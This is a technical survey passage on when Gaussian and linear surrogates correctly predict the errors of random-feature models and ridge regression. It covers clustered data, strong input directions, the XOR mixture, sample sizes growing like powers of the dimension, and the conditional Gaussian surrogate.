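where z is standard Gaussian and independent of x and its label. The noise comes from the fluctuation. Each training example contributes a little to it, so it should be nearly Gaussian, and its inner product with a fresh x has almost the same variance α² for every x. The average ā is different because it points towards whatever predicts the label. If the data have clusters or heavy tails along that direction, ⟨ā, x⟩ keeps them. Adding independent Gaussian noise cannot turn a non-Gaussian variable into an exactly Gaussian one, so the score is Gaussian only if the projection ⟨ā, x⟩ is.

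However, the noise can hide the fact that ⟨ā, x⟩ is not Gaussian. If ⟨ā, x⟩ takes the values ±1 equally often and α = 2, the score's excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, is only −0.08, compared with −2 without noise. Averaging the weights over several training sets and plotting ⟨ā, x⟩ is therefore a more sensitive test than plotting the score of one trained model.

Parts of this theory are unproved. Yaakoubi and colleagues prove that the trained weights concentrate for smooth convex losses and strongly convex penalties. The formula for the score relies on minimizer universality, for which they say a proof is in preparation. They know of no counterexample in the proportional regime. Their equations for calculating ā and α without training depend on the stability of the solution and on a further conjecture that the convex Gaussian min-max theorem extends to non-Gaussian data. Their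 formula for ridge regression formally depends on the same conjecture, but they also derive the formula from standard resolvent results. Earlier work had already proved performance universality for squared loss in several settings.

They also tested the theory on MNIST, with digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other. The projection-plus-noise formula closely matched the histogram of scores, but a Gaussian with the right mean and variance did not. Training on Gaussian data with the images' mean and covariance gave substantially different performance from training on the images. Loureiro and colleagues obtained good predictions on MNIST for the squared error of ridge regression, which is a different setting, so the two results are consistent.

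### The order of checks

The first check below is the most direct. The later ones help find the cause of a failure and judge how far a successful prediction extends.

1. Retrain on Gaussian data. Estimate the mean and covariance of the features, and their covariance with the label, from many more examples than there are features. Draw Gaussian data with these moments, train with the same loss, penalty and n, and compare the errors with those on real data. The difference matters if it exceeds the variation between random subsamples. For classification, one must also choose a rule that turns Gaussian features into labels, and Loureiro and colleagues leave open which rule works best. It helps to run a second version in which Gaussian inputs with the measured covariance pass through the real first layer. If this version matches the real data and the Gaussian features do not, the nonlinear features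 are at fault rather than the inputs.

2. Plot a histogram of the score on fresh examples. Training examples will not do, because Hu and Lu found non-Gaussian training scores even where the equivalence holds. For balanced ±1 labels there is a shortcut: a Gaussian score cannot have a mean squared error below 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. A lower test error proves that the score is not Gaussian. If both the training loss and the error of interest are squared, a failure here does not rule out the surrogate.

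3. Look for spikes aligned with the labels. Compute the eigenvalues of the centered kernel matrix on the training data and pick out any that lie apart from the rest. For each, calculate the squared cosine between its eigenvector and the vector of centered labels. For an unrelated eigenvector this is about 1/n, or 0.001 with 1,024 samples, so a value of 0.1 is a strong sign that the labels depend on that direction. The entries of the eigenvector also show whether the data form clusters along it.

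4. Compare the network with a plain linear model. In the linear surrogate, an infinitely wide random-feature network makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs. If a wide network clearly beats ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty, its nonlinear features carry information that the linear surrogate treats as noise. A Gaussian model with the measured feature covariance may still predict the error, and so may the exact kernel.

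5. Repeat the comparison at several values of n and p. A gap due to finite size should shrink as both grow in proportion. Wei and colleagues saw this with GCV, whose predictions tended to improve with n at a fixed value of nλ. A gap that stays the same or widens suggests that the surrogate is missing some structure in the data. Agreement at one size is weak support for predictions at another, particularly if n is much larger there relative to d.

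## When clusters or dominant directions in the data break the surrogate

The surrogate replaces the activation's nonlinear remainder with noise unrelated to the label. This works as long as every feature is only weakly correlated with the direction that determines the label. A few high-variance directions, or well-separated clusters, can strengthen these correlations until the remainder can help predict the label.

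### How strong a direction has to be

Take Gaussian inputs and a label y = f(⟨β, x⟩). Scale everything so that ⟨β, x⟩ and each ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ have variance one, and let ρⱼ be the correlation between the two. If c₁, c₂, … are the Hermite coefficients of f, the covariance between feature j and the label is

μ1c₁ρⱼ + μ2c₂ρⱼ² + μ3c₃ρⱼ³ + …

plus a constant that disappears after centring. Ridge regression uses all p of these covariances together, so the length of the vector they form matters more than any single one. The terms of degree k contribute a length of order √p·ρᵏ, where ρ is the typical size of a correlation. For isotropic inputs, ρ is about 1/√d. With p proportional to d, the linear terms then have a combined length of order 1, while that of the quadratic terms shrinks like 1/√d. For the quadratic terms to survive, ρ has to be as large as d^(−1/4). With random weights, this requires a variance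 of about √d along β instead of 1.

Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features*, studied inputs with one strong direction u. The inputs have covariance I + θuuᵀ, and α = ⟨u, β⟩ measures how well the strong direction lines up with the target. The correlations are then

ρⱼ = ⟨wⱼ, β + θαu⟩/√(1 + θα²)

The strong direction matters only if the label depends on it. At d = 400, a typical correlation is 0.05 without a strong direction. With θ = 20, it rises to 0.22 if u and β coincide, but only to about 0.07 if u is a random direction unrelated to β.

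Demir and Doğan proved that the linear surrogate gives the correct training and test errors if

θα/√(1 + θα²)

stays bounded as the dimensions grow. Above this boundary they use a polynomial surrogate like the one for in-context learning, keeping the activation's Hermite terms below some degree l. It is accurate if no correlation exceeds a constant times d^(−1/l), so stronger correlations require more terms. The proof covers odd activations and values of θ that grow more slowly than √d.

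As they point out, the boundary is only a sufficient condition, and it seems to be a cautious one. If u = β, the expression is about √θ, so any growing θ violates the condition. But the combined length of the quadratic terms is of order θ/√d, which still vanishes for every θ the proof covers. So in the limit, the linear surrogate should fail only once θ is comparable to √d. The simulations fit this estimate. At d = 400 (√d = 20) with u = β, the best linear activation and the best cubic one had nearly the same test error until θ reached about 11. With θ fixed at 20, the two errors were nearly equal for α up to 0.3 and clearly different for α above 0.6.

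A Hermite term in the features also contributes only if the target has a term of the same degree, because the contribution contains the product μₖcₖ. The ReLU equals t/2 + |t|/2, so its only odd term is the linear one. Tanh has no even terms, so the two functions share only the linear term. In simulations with θ = 20 and u = β, the linear surrogate was accurate for tanh features with a ReLU target and for ReLU features with a tanh target, but it failed when the features and target used the same function. The polynomial surrogate was accurate in all four cases.

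A nonlinear network can do worse than a linear one even when nonlinear terms survive. In the same setting, the best linear activation had lower test error than the ReLU at intermediate sample sizes, where the ReLU's error reached its double-descent peak.

Demir and Doğan also tested the boundary on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles, with d = p = 3,072 and n = 4,000. They varied the correlation between images and labels by mixing true labels with random ones. The polynomial surrogate matched the network's test error throughout, but the linear surrogate's error moved further from the network's as the correlation grew stronger. Adding enough Gaussian noise to the images made the linear surrogate correct when the correlation was weak, but it still failed when the correlation was strong. The failure therefore depended on the labels as well as the covariance of the images.

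### Mixtures of Gaussian clusters

Two clusters with centres at μ and −μ add a variance of ‖μ‖² along μ. They can also make the distribution along μ bimodal, which a covariance matrix does not show. Several papers examine when a Gaussian can still replace such data for linear models trained directly on the clustered vectors, which may be raw inputs or a network's features. Their conclusions seem to conflict.

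Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) give the result most favorable to the surrogate in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*. They label each point +1 or −1 at random, with equal probability. If all clusters have the same covariance, the limiting training loss equals that of a single Gaussian with this covariance, wherever the centres are. The result holds for convex losses that do not change when the score and the label both switch sign, such as the squared, logistic and hinge losses. Because the labels are independent of the clusters, aligning the weights with the differences between centres does not lower the loss, and the centres drop out of the equations.

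For the squared loss ½(y − s)² with a vanishing penalty, even the covariances do not matter. With p coordinates and n > p samples, the training loss tends to ½(1 − p/n) for every mixture, which is 0.25 at n = 2p. For other losses, or with a larger penalty, unequal covariances do matter. Gerace and colleagues showed this with a mixture whose covariances were very unequal, though the deviations were small. Features computed from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images matched the single-Gaussian curves. These results concern only training loss, because the labels are random and cannot be predicted on fresh data.

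Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, replaced the coin tosses with labels that depend on ⟨β, x⟩. If β is uncorrelated with the cluster centres and the clusters share a covariance, a single Gaussian again gives the right training error, and now also the right test error. The proof needs a symmetric loss and a target with matching symmetry. If β is correlated with the centres, the errors usually change. For ridge regression on two clusters with identity covariance, a linear target with ‖β‖² = r² and label noise of variance τ², their result can take the form

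test error = n/(n − dη²) · [τ² + (1 − η)²(r² − ⟨μ, β⟩²·(‖μ‖²η² + 2η − 1)/(1 + ‖μ‖²η)²)]

Here η is the fraction of a coefficient that remains after the ridge penalty shrinks it, in directions perpendicular to μ. It equals 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the effective penalty from the previous section. With n = 2d, η = 0.5, r² = 1, ‖μ‖² = 4 and no label noise, the test error is 0.286 if β is perpendicular to μ and 0.159 if it is parallel.

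The single Gaussian in this comparison has the covariance of one cluster, which leaves out the spread between clusters. If one puts the total covariance I + μμᵀ into the formula for measured covariances from the previous section, the result is exactly the formula above. For the squared error of ridge regression, one Gaussian is therefore still enough, provided that its covariance includes the distance between the clusters. With a vanishing penalty and n > d, even this is unnecessary, because η tends to 1 and the error becomes τ²n/(n − d) for every β. (The paper gives η = 0 for this limit, but its formulas need η = 1.)

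The surrogate is harder to repair for logistic regression, because the error depends on the whole distribution of the score. In simulations with d = 500, Pesce and colleagues found that even a small correlation between β and the centres made the single-Gaussian prediction of the training loss wrong.

Pesce and colleagues also tried real images with labels from a random linear function. After a random feature map, a single Gaussian predicted both training and test errors. With raw pixels, wavelet features or random orthogonal projections of grayscale CIFAR-10, it predicted the training error but not the test error. They attribute the failure to clusters with different covariances, which a random feature map seems to make more alike.

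When the label is the cluster, as in ordinary classification, the weights are bound to line up with the cluster centres. A natural remedy is to keep the clusters and make only the data within each one Gaussian. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) supports this replacement for a range of learning methods, including some applied to random features and to images from generative networks. It assumes that the score is approximately Gaussian within each class. Mai and Liao (2024) point out in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* that this assumption cannot be verified from the data distribution alone.

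Mai and Liao looked for a condition that can be. In their model, each input is a sum of independent factors,

x = Σₖ (y·sₖ + eₖ)vₖ

where the vₖ are fixed vectors, the eₖ are noise terms with variance one, and y = ±1 is the class. Only a fixed number of factors have a signal sₖ > 0. Mai and Liao proved that the classification errors match those of the Gaussian mixture exactly when the noise in these informative factors is Gaussian. The other factors can have almost any distribution, because the score averages over a great many of them.

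For a single factor with s = √2, the shape of the noise distribution affects how well the factor's sign predicts the class. If the noise is ±1, the factor is 2.41 or 0.41 in one class and −0.41 or −2.41 in the other, so its sign always gives the correct class. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance, the sign gives the wrong class 7.9% of the time.

The squared loss is unusual because a classifier trained with it on the real data performs the same on any given test set as one trained on the matching Gaussian mixture. Its accuracy on real data can still differ from the Gaussian prediction, because the test data are not Gaussian. In effect, the squared loss cannot use the shape of the informative factors' distributions. In a simulation with 800 samples in 200 dimensions and ±1 noise in one informative factor, the logistic loss was more accurate than the squared loss with the best possible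 penalty, but it had no advantage on the matching Gaussian mixture.

These papers conflict less than they seem to, because they use different labels and replace the data with different Gaussian models, and Gerace and colleagues consider only the training loss. All of their results also fit the projection-plus-noise account in the previous section, in which non-Gaussian structure matters only along directions that predict the label. Coin-toss labels provide no such direction, a random target rarely aligns with the direction between clusters, and class labels always do.

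### The XOR problem

In all of these examples, a linear rule can do better than chance. A harder test for the linear surrogate is a problem that only a nonlinear rule can solve. One such problem is the XOR mixture, which has four equally likely clusters centred at ±ru₁ and ±ru₂, where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Points from the clusters at ±ru₁ have label 1, and points from the clusters at ±ru₂ have label −1. The noise around each centre is standard Gaussian in all d dimensions, and r² is the signal-to-noise ratio.

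Since x and −x are equally likely and have the same label, a linear rule without an intercept is right exactly half the time. An intercept can raise this to at most 75%. A quadratic rule, the sign of ⟨u₁, x⟩² − ⟨u₂, x⟩², solves the problem with the lowest possible error,

½(1 − erf(r/2)²)

which is 14% at r = 2 and about 0.002% at r = 6.

Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, compared random features with small networks in which both layers learn. A network with four ReLU neurons came close to the lowest possible error at every signal strength, with a number of samples proportional to d. Random features with fixed r did no better than guessing in the proportional regime. For a cluster with centre m, the average of feature j is approximately

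E[σ(⟨wⱼ, m⟩ + G)] ≈ μ0 + μ1⟨wⱼ, m⟩

because ⟨wⱼ, m⟩ is only of order r/√d. The feature map therefore moves the four centres linearly, and they still form an XOR pattern in feature space.

Refinetti and colleagues found that the error of random features depends on the single quantity

√d/(r·min(n, p)^(1/4))

and that learning requires this to be small or moderate. At fixed r, the network needs on the order of d² samples and d² features. If n and p are only proportional to d, r² must grow like √d, the same threshold as for a single strong direction. They worked out the dependence on p for unlimited samples and took the role of n from earlier studies. Making the network infinitely wide does not help, so kernel methods have the same limitation.

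The calculation for trained networks starts from weights that already overlap slightly with the cluster centres, so it excludes the samples needed to find the centres from a random start. In 2023, Glasgow showed that gradient descent can learn XOR from a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors.

### A quadratic equivalent

Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, examined how the XOR labels appear in the kernel matrix ΦΦᵀ/p of a random-feature network. They looked for spikes in its spectrum and asked whether the matching eigenvectors align with the labels. If one does, a linear rule on that eigenvector can at least partly separate the classes. They used alignment as a proxy for learnability and did not derive a test error.

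Write an input as x = m + z, where m is its cluster centre and z its noise. Expanding the activation around ⟨wⱼ, z⟩ and averaging the derivatives gives the quadratic equivalent:

σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) ≈ σ(⟨wⱼ, z⟩) + μ1⟨wⱼ, m⟩ + (μ2/√2)⟨wⱼ, m⟩²

Cranston and colleagues proved for smooth centred activations that the error of this approximation, divided by √p, tends to zero in operator norm as the dimensions grow in proportion. This holds even when r² grows as fast as √n.

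The linear term has opposite signs in the two clusters of a class, so its eigenvectors show which cluster a point comes from, but their contributions cancel when averaged over the class. The quadratic term is the same for m and −m and differs between the classes, so it is the only one of the three terms that can reveal the label. Its contribution disappears if μ2 = 0.

Tanh has μ2 = 0, and centring does not change this because tanh already has mean zero. Tanh must also fail because it is odd: replacing x by −x flips the sign of every feature and of the network's output, but the label stays the same. The network is therefore right half the time, or at most 75% of the time with an intercept on the output, for any random weights, signal strength and number of samples. An even activation with μ2 = 0 could still separate the classes through its degree-four term, but by the same counting as before,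 r² would have to grow like d^(3/4) in the proportional regime.

A nonzero μ2 can also make the noise term σ(⟨wⱼ, z⟩) produce two spikes, even on data with no clusters. These spikes do not appear if |μ2| is smaller than |μ1|, as it is for the ReLU, but Cranston and colleagues observed them with cosine activations. Counting spikes is therefore an unreliable way to detect structure, so the check in the previous section also compares the eigenvectors with the labels.

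### Four settings for the same network

Cranston and colleagues analyzed four cases. In the last three, alignment also requires the signal to exceed a threshold.

| Case | Signal r² | Samples | First-layer weights | Can a spike align with the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signal | Fixed | n proportional to d | Random | No |
| Large signal | Grows like √n | n proportional to d | Random | Yes, if μ2 ≠ 0 |
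| Pretrained weights | Fixed | n proportional to d | Random plus one strong direction | Yes, if μ2 ≠ 0 |
| Many samples | Fixed | n proportional to d² | Random | Yes, if μ2 ≠ 0 |

The quadratic term adds a matrix whose size is of order √n·ρ², where ρ is the typical size of ⟨wⱼ, m⟩. In the ordinary case, ρ is about r/√d and the term vanishes. ρ is larger when the data contain a large signal or when the weights W are pretrained. In the remaining case, n is larger instead.

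The main simulations used n = 5,000 and d = p = 15,000 with a centred ReLU. At r² = 36, two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest. Plotted along their eigenvectors, the samples formed four clouds in the original XOR arrangement, where no line can separate the two classes. The network fails here even though the best quadratic rule would make about two mistakes in 100,000.

At r² = 1,225, the two largest eigenvalues were about 153, and their eigenvectors still distinguished only clusters. Two more eigenvalues had separated from the bulk, and the fourth eigenvector aligned with the labels, so a straight line could now separate the classes. The quadratic term's contribution to the kernel matrix grows like r⁴, so it was about 1,160 times as large as before. But this requires a very strong signal, with each cluster centre 35 standard deviations from the origin.

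Two further activations show the roles of μ1 and μ2. After centring, √(t² + 1) − 1 is even and has μ1 = 0. It produced no spikes at r² = 36 but two at r² = 625, where the second eigenvector aligned with the labels. Tanh at r² = 625 gave only the two linear spikes, and the classes remained inseparable.

To imitate a pretrained first layer, Cranston and colleagues added a rank-one matrix to the random weights. This shifts each weight vector by a random amount along the all-ones direction, which is also the direction u₂ of one pair of clusters. With n = p = 8,000, d = 4,000 and r² = 36, a spike aligned with the labels appeared after they removed the direction of the largest eigenvalue. The weights are independent of the test data, but the problem depends on the added direction, so this case assumes that training has already found a useful direction.

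They also tried weights from a real network, using the first layer of a 20-layer network trained for 50 steps to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. When they applied this layer to XOR data with r² = 36, the kernel matrix had four spikes, and the fourth eigenvector aligned almost perfectly with the XOR labels, although the network had not been trained on XOR data. One possible reason is that the vector with equal entries corresponds to overall brightness in images, and a network trained on photographs is likely to respond to brightness. It is unclear whether the weights would help as much if the clusters lay along random directions.

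**Many samples.** When n and p both grow like d², the kernel matrix keeps its quadratic part even at a fixed signal. With γ the limit of 2n/d², the kernel averaged over the random weights has a spike aligned with the labels if

r⁴/4 > 1/√γ

and a second condition ensures that the spike survives at finite width. More samples lower the threshold, but only slowly, since r² has to exceed 2γ^(−1/4). Cranston and colleagues tested this with n = 15,000, p = 20,000 and d = 150, for which the first condition requires r² to be above about 1.9. At r² = 6.25, a single spike aligned with the labels.

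The spike is hard to find in practice because the full matrix also has about d large eigenvalues from the linear term and possibly others from the quadratic term. In the analysis, a projection that depends on the activation and the inputs, but not the labels, removes these other eigenvalues.

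## When the sample grows faster than the input dimension

In the proportional regime, a random-feature network learns at best the linear part of its target, and the linear surrogate replaces the nonlinear part of the activation with noise. Given enough data, the same network also learns quadratic and higher terms. The surrogate then mispredicts the network's error, even when the inputs have no structure.

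### Counting coefficients

A purely quadratic function of d variables has d(d+1)/2 coefficients, one for each square xᵢ² and one for each product xᵢxⱼ. At d = 100 that makes 5,050. Each input therefore supplies a vector of 5,050 quadratic terms, and after centring, the vectors of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular. As long as n is far below 5,050, whatever the network fits through these terms at one input has almost no effect on its predictions at others, which is how independent noise behaves. As n approaches 5,050, the vectors start to fill the space, and the data begin to determine the quadratic coefficients. (This is why the degree-two term of the kernel expansion survives at this scale.)

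The number of coefficients of degree k is about dᵏ/k!. For cubic terms at d = 100, there are 171,700. To learn them all, the network needs roughly that many samples. It also needs about that many features, because p output weights cannot match more than p independent coefficients.

The activation also matters because it determines the weight μk of the degree-k terms. For the ReLU, μ2² = 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080, which is 88% of μ⋆², so most of what the linear surrogate models as noise becomes usable once n and p are of order d². Tanh has no quadratic term, so by the same count its linear surrogate should remain valid for ridge regression until n and p both approach d³.

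### A surrogate that fails at ten samples per dimension

For inputs on a sphere, the kernel of an infinitely wide network has one distinct eigenvalue for each degree k, equal to μk² divided by the number of polynomials of that degree. A centred ReLU network at d = 100 has 100 linear eigenvalues of 0.0025, about 5,050 quadratic ones of 0.000016, and a huge number of much smaller ones that add up to 0.011. The test error can be calculated from these eigenvalues with the formula for measured covariances in the section on testing.

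The table compares this error with the linear surrogate's prediction, without an explicit penalty. The mixed target has a linear and a quadratic part, each with variance 0.5, and no label noise. The noisy linear target has r² = 1 and τ² = 0.5, as in the earlier worked example.

| Samples n | Mixed target: linear surrogate | Mixed target: full kernel | Noisy linear target: linear surrogate | Noisy linear target: full kernel |
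|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

The surrogate is accurate at two samples per dimension but clearly wrong at ten (1,000 samples), even though that is only a fifth of the number of quadratic coefficients. For the mixed target, it overestimates the network's error because its own error cannot fall below the variance of the quadratic part.

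The linear surrogate greatly underestimates the error for the noisy linear target. The target has no quadratic part, but the network uses its quadratic features to fit the label noise, which increases the error most near n = 5,050. Five times as much data raises the error from 0.14 to 0.46. A suitable explicit penalty would prevent most of this increase.

### A staircase of polynomial degrees

In 2021 Ghorbani and co-authors worked out which part of a target a random-feature model can learn when one of n and p grows like a power of d and the other is infinite. If the finite one lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the model learns only the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari extended the result in 2022 to finite n and p, where the smaller of the two determines the degree. With n = d^2.5 and p = d^1.5, for example, the model learns only the linear part.

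Tangent models, which are first-order Taylor expansions of a network in its weights, follow a similar rule based on the number of parameters instead of neurons. A two-layer network with d^1.5 neurons has about d^2.5 first-layer weights, so its tangent model can represent quadratic functions, whereas random features of the same width can represent only linear ones.

The test error, plotted against the logarithm of n, thus falls in steps, one per degree. This left open what happens on the steps themselves, where n or p is proportional to a whole power of d, and at n = p. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, answered this for ridge regression with inputs and weights on spheres. When n and p both grow like dˡ, the finite-width formulas of Mei and Montanari still apply after the following replacements.

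| Proportional regime | n and p of order dˡ |
|---|---|
| d, including in the penalty | dˡ/ℓ! |
| μ1 | μℓ |
| μ⋆ | The size of all activation terms above degree ℓ |
| Variance r² of the target's linear part | Variance of its degree-ℓ part |
| Variance F² of its nonlinear part | Variance of all parts above degree ℓ |

The model learns everything below degree ℓ perfectly and treats everything above it as noise. For the infinitely wide ReLU network with n = d² (two samples per quadratic coefficient), the factor is 0.02 on the signal and 0.65 on the noise, compared with 0.07 and 0.42 with two samples per linear coefficient. The network has less built-in penalty in the quadratic case because the terms above degree two are small compared with the quadratic term.

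The theorem requires a fixed λ > 0 and nonzero Hermite coefficients up to degree ℓ, which excludes the ReLU for ℓ ≥ 3. It also assumes that the target's coefficients of degree ℓ and above are random, though Hu and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for any fixed target.

The familiar peak at n = p can interrupt the staircase. In networks wider than n, a second kind of peak can appear at n = dˡ/ℓ!, when the sample is just large enough to fit all coefficients of degree ℓ. The noisy linear target in the table shows this second kind. This kind occurs only with label noise or a higher-degree part in the target, and it disappears when the penalty or the activation's higher-degree terms are large enough.

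As a rule of thumb, Hu and colleagues take the test error to be about the larger of the error with infinite width and the error with infinite data. Once p is many times n, extra features barely reduce the test error. An earlier theorem by Rudi and Rosasco requires only about √n features to match the infinitely wide model. It doesn't conflict with the high-dimensional results because it fixes the input dimension, restricts the target to a smoother class of functions, and describes how fast the error decreases rather than its exact value.

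### The staircase in a simulation

Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2024), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, reached a similar picture with the replica method. They replaced the network's score with a noisy polynomial,

s = μ0 Σⱼ aⱼ + Σₖ μk Σⱼ aⱼhₖ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) + noise, for k = 1, …, L

where L is log p/log d rounded down, and the noise has the variance of all terms above degree L. This is a polynomial surrogate like the one for in-context learning, with the width setting its degree.

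Their main simulation used d = 30, 10,000 features and almost no penalty. The activation was the ELU, which equals t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 for negative t. The label was the sign of a random polynomial with equal linear and quadratic parts, and training used the squared loss. Averaged over 50 runs, the classification error fell when n was of order d, as the model learned the linear part. A model that has learned only this part misclassifies 25% of inputs. The error fell again when n was of order d², then peaked near n = 10,000, where the sample size equals the number of features. The predicted errors followed the simulated ones over several orders of magnitude, even though d = 30 is small for a high-dimensional limit.

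With a purely linear target, the drop near d² became a peak. The best width was larger than n with 40 samples and smaller than n with 200 or 400. Near n = p, the theory correctly predicted the location of the peak but not its exact height.

For a purely cubic target, a ReLU network stayed at 50% error no matter how many samples it had, because μ3 = 0. An ELU network learned the same target.

### Formulas that need no choice of scaling

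A real dataset has a single n, p and d. At d = 100, a sample of 5,000 could count as 50d or as d²/2, and the two readings lead to different formulas. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, avoid the choice. Their formulas apply at finite n and p, whatever the input dimension, and use only the eigenvalues ψⱼ of the infinitely wide network's kernel, the target's coefficients bⱼ along the eigenfunctions, the noise and the penalty. In the notation used here, the central equation can take the form

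nλ = ν(n − T)(p − T), where T = Σⱼ ψⱼ/(ψⱼ + ν)

The unknown ν is an effective penalty, and T measures how many directions the model fits. Since both brackets must be positive, T stays below both n and p, and it approaches the smaller of the two as λ goes to zero. The model fits directions with large eigenvalues first. In the ReLU example, it fits the 100 linear directions and then the quadratic ones, so the staircase follows from the equation without any assumption about powers of d.

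For a vanishing penalty and p < n, the test error against the noiseless target becomes

[n Σⱼ bⱼ²ν/(ψⱼ + ν) + pτ²]/(n − p)

With the noisy linear target and n = 5,000, a network with 600 features has an error of 0.14, compared with 0.46 at infinite width. The narrow network has too few features to fit much of the noise. This agrees with Aguirre-López and colleagues' simulations for linear targets.

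The theorem requires the features to satisfy a concentration condition. Applying the formulas also requires the eigenvalues, which have a simple form only for idealized inputs. On real data, one can instead use generalized cross-validation, which Hu and colleagues proved consistent at every polynomial scaling they studied.

### A Gaussian model with quadratic terms

The polynomial surrogate is still nonlinear in x. One can go further and replace each polynomial in x with an independent Gaussian variable of the same variance. When n and p are of order d², this gives

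σ(Wx) → μ0·1 + μ1Wg₁ + μ2V₂g₂ + μ₊z

Here g₁, g₂ and z are independent standard Gaussian vectors of lengths d, d(d+1)/2 and p. The matrix V₂ holds the coefficients of each h₂(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) in the basis of quadratic Hermite polynomials, and μ₊² is the variance of the activation's terms above degree two. The features are again linear in Gaussian variables, but g₂ adds about d²/2 of these variables. For ridge regression, Hu and colleagues proved that, at any polynomial scaling, a Gaussian model of this type has the same limiting training and test errors as the network. They also warned that the equivalence generally fails for other losses.

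Wen and colleagues showed how the Gaussian model fails. It treats g₂ as independent of g₁, whereas in the network h₂(⟨u, x⟩) is uncorrelated with ⟨u, x⟩ but still determined by it. If the label depends on ⟨u, x⟩, it can therefore also be related to h₂(⟨u, x⟩), and the Gaussian model omits this relationship.

### The chi-squared term

Their simplest example drops the random weights and fits all quadratic Hermite polynomials directly. A predictor of this kind corresponds to a symmetric d × d matrix B:

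s = (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2

In the eigenbasis of B, this is a sum of d independent terms bᵢ(gᵢ² − 1)/√2, where bᵢ are the eigenvalues and gᵢ are standard Gaussian variables. Suppose that Σ bᵢ² = 1, so that s has variance one. Its fourth moment is then

E[s⁴] = 3 + 12 Σᵢ bᵢ⁴

A Gaussian variable has a fourth moment of 3. If all d eigenvalues have similar size, the excess is about 12/d and s is nearly Gaussian. If a single eigenvalue equals 1, the excess is 12 in every dimension. (By a theorem of Nualart and Peccati, a sequence of Hermite polynomials of fixed degree and unit variance becomes Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment tends to 3.)

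Now let the label be s for some matrix B⋆, and fit it by ridge regression. Wen and colleagues show that the fitted matrix is

B̂ = αB⋆ + B⊥

where α is a shrinkage factor and every eigenvalue of B⊥ tends to zero. The estimation error B⊥ therefore adds Gaussian noise to the score, with some standard deviation v. Everything else depends on B⋆. For a random quadratic target, all eigenvalues of B⋆ are small, so label and score are jointly Gaussian in the limit. For the single-index target h₂(⟨u, x⟩), B⋆ equals uuᵀ, and the score is approximately

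α(G² − 1)/√2 + vG′

with G = ⟨u, x⟩ and G′ an independent Gaussian variable. The first term is a centred chi-squared variable, and it remains in the limit.

The Gaussian model has the correct means and covariances, so it gives the correct squared error, but it gives the wrong sign probabilities. The label h₂(⟨u, x⟩) is positive for 32% of inputs, while its Gaussian replacement is positive for 50%. With α = 1 and v = 0.5, label and score have different signs for 16.8% of inputs, but the Gaussian model predicts 14.8%. Training with a loss other than squared loss causes a similar problem, because the trained weights then depend on more than covariances, as in the section on classification.

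### The four-way experiment

Wen and colleagues tested this with random ReLU features at d = 50 and n = 0.5d² = 1,250, the simulation mentioned in the section on testing. They used two targets:

y₁ = 1 + 2h₂(⟨u, x⟩) + h₃(⟨u, x⟩)

y₂ = 1 + 2q₂(x) + q₃(x)

where q₂ and q₃ are random Hermite polynomials of degree two and three with variance one. The Gaussian model makes the same prediction for both, since its moments don't reveal whether the quadratic part lies along one direction or is spread over all of them. The table shows where this prediction matched the network's test error.

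| Training loss | Test loss | Single-index target y₁ | Random polynomial y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Yes | Yes |
| Squared | Share of wrong signs | No | Yes |
| Hinge | Squared | No | Yes |
| Hinge | Share of wrong signs | No | Yes |

The inputs were isotropic Gaussian vectors, so the clusters and dominant directions of the previous section did not cause the failure. A large sample and a target with low-dimensional structure were enough to cause it. The experiment also explains why Aguirre-López and colleagues could treat the score as Gaussian and still predict classification errors well. Their targets were random polynomials, whereas for a single-index target the same approximation would give wrong classification errors.

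### The conditional Gaussian surrogate

The repair is to leave the important direction alone and make everything else Gaussian. For a label that depends on t = ⟨u, x⟩, the conditional Gaussian surrogate of Wen and colleagues is

σ(Wx) → μ0·1 + μ1r₁t + μ2r₂h₂(t) + g

The vector r₁ = Wu contains the overlaps ⟨wⱼ, u⟩, and r₂ contains their squares. The label still comes from the true t. The Gaussian vector g is independent of t, has mean zero, and has covariance

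μ1²(WWᵀ − r₁r₁ᵀ) + μ2²(WWᵀ ∘ WWᵀ − r₂r₂ᵀ) + μ₊²I

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. One can calculate this matrix directly from W, without forming the much larger matrix V₂.

The surrogate adds only the chi-squared variable h₂(t) to the Gaussian model. Its contribution has length μ₂‖r₂‖, where ‖r₂‖ is about √(3p)/d. This length is of order one when p grows like d² but vanishes when p grows like d, so the correction is unnecessary in the proportional regime. The matching cubic vector has length about √(15p)/d^(3/2), which vanishes in both regimes. If the label depends on s directions, the surrogate keeps s(s + 1)/2 quadratic terms. If the label depends only on polynomials that are nearly Gaussian, like q₂ and q₃, the surrogate reduces to the Gaussian model.

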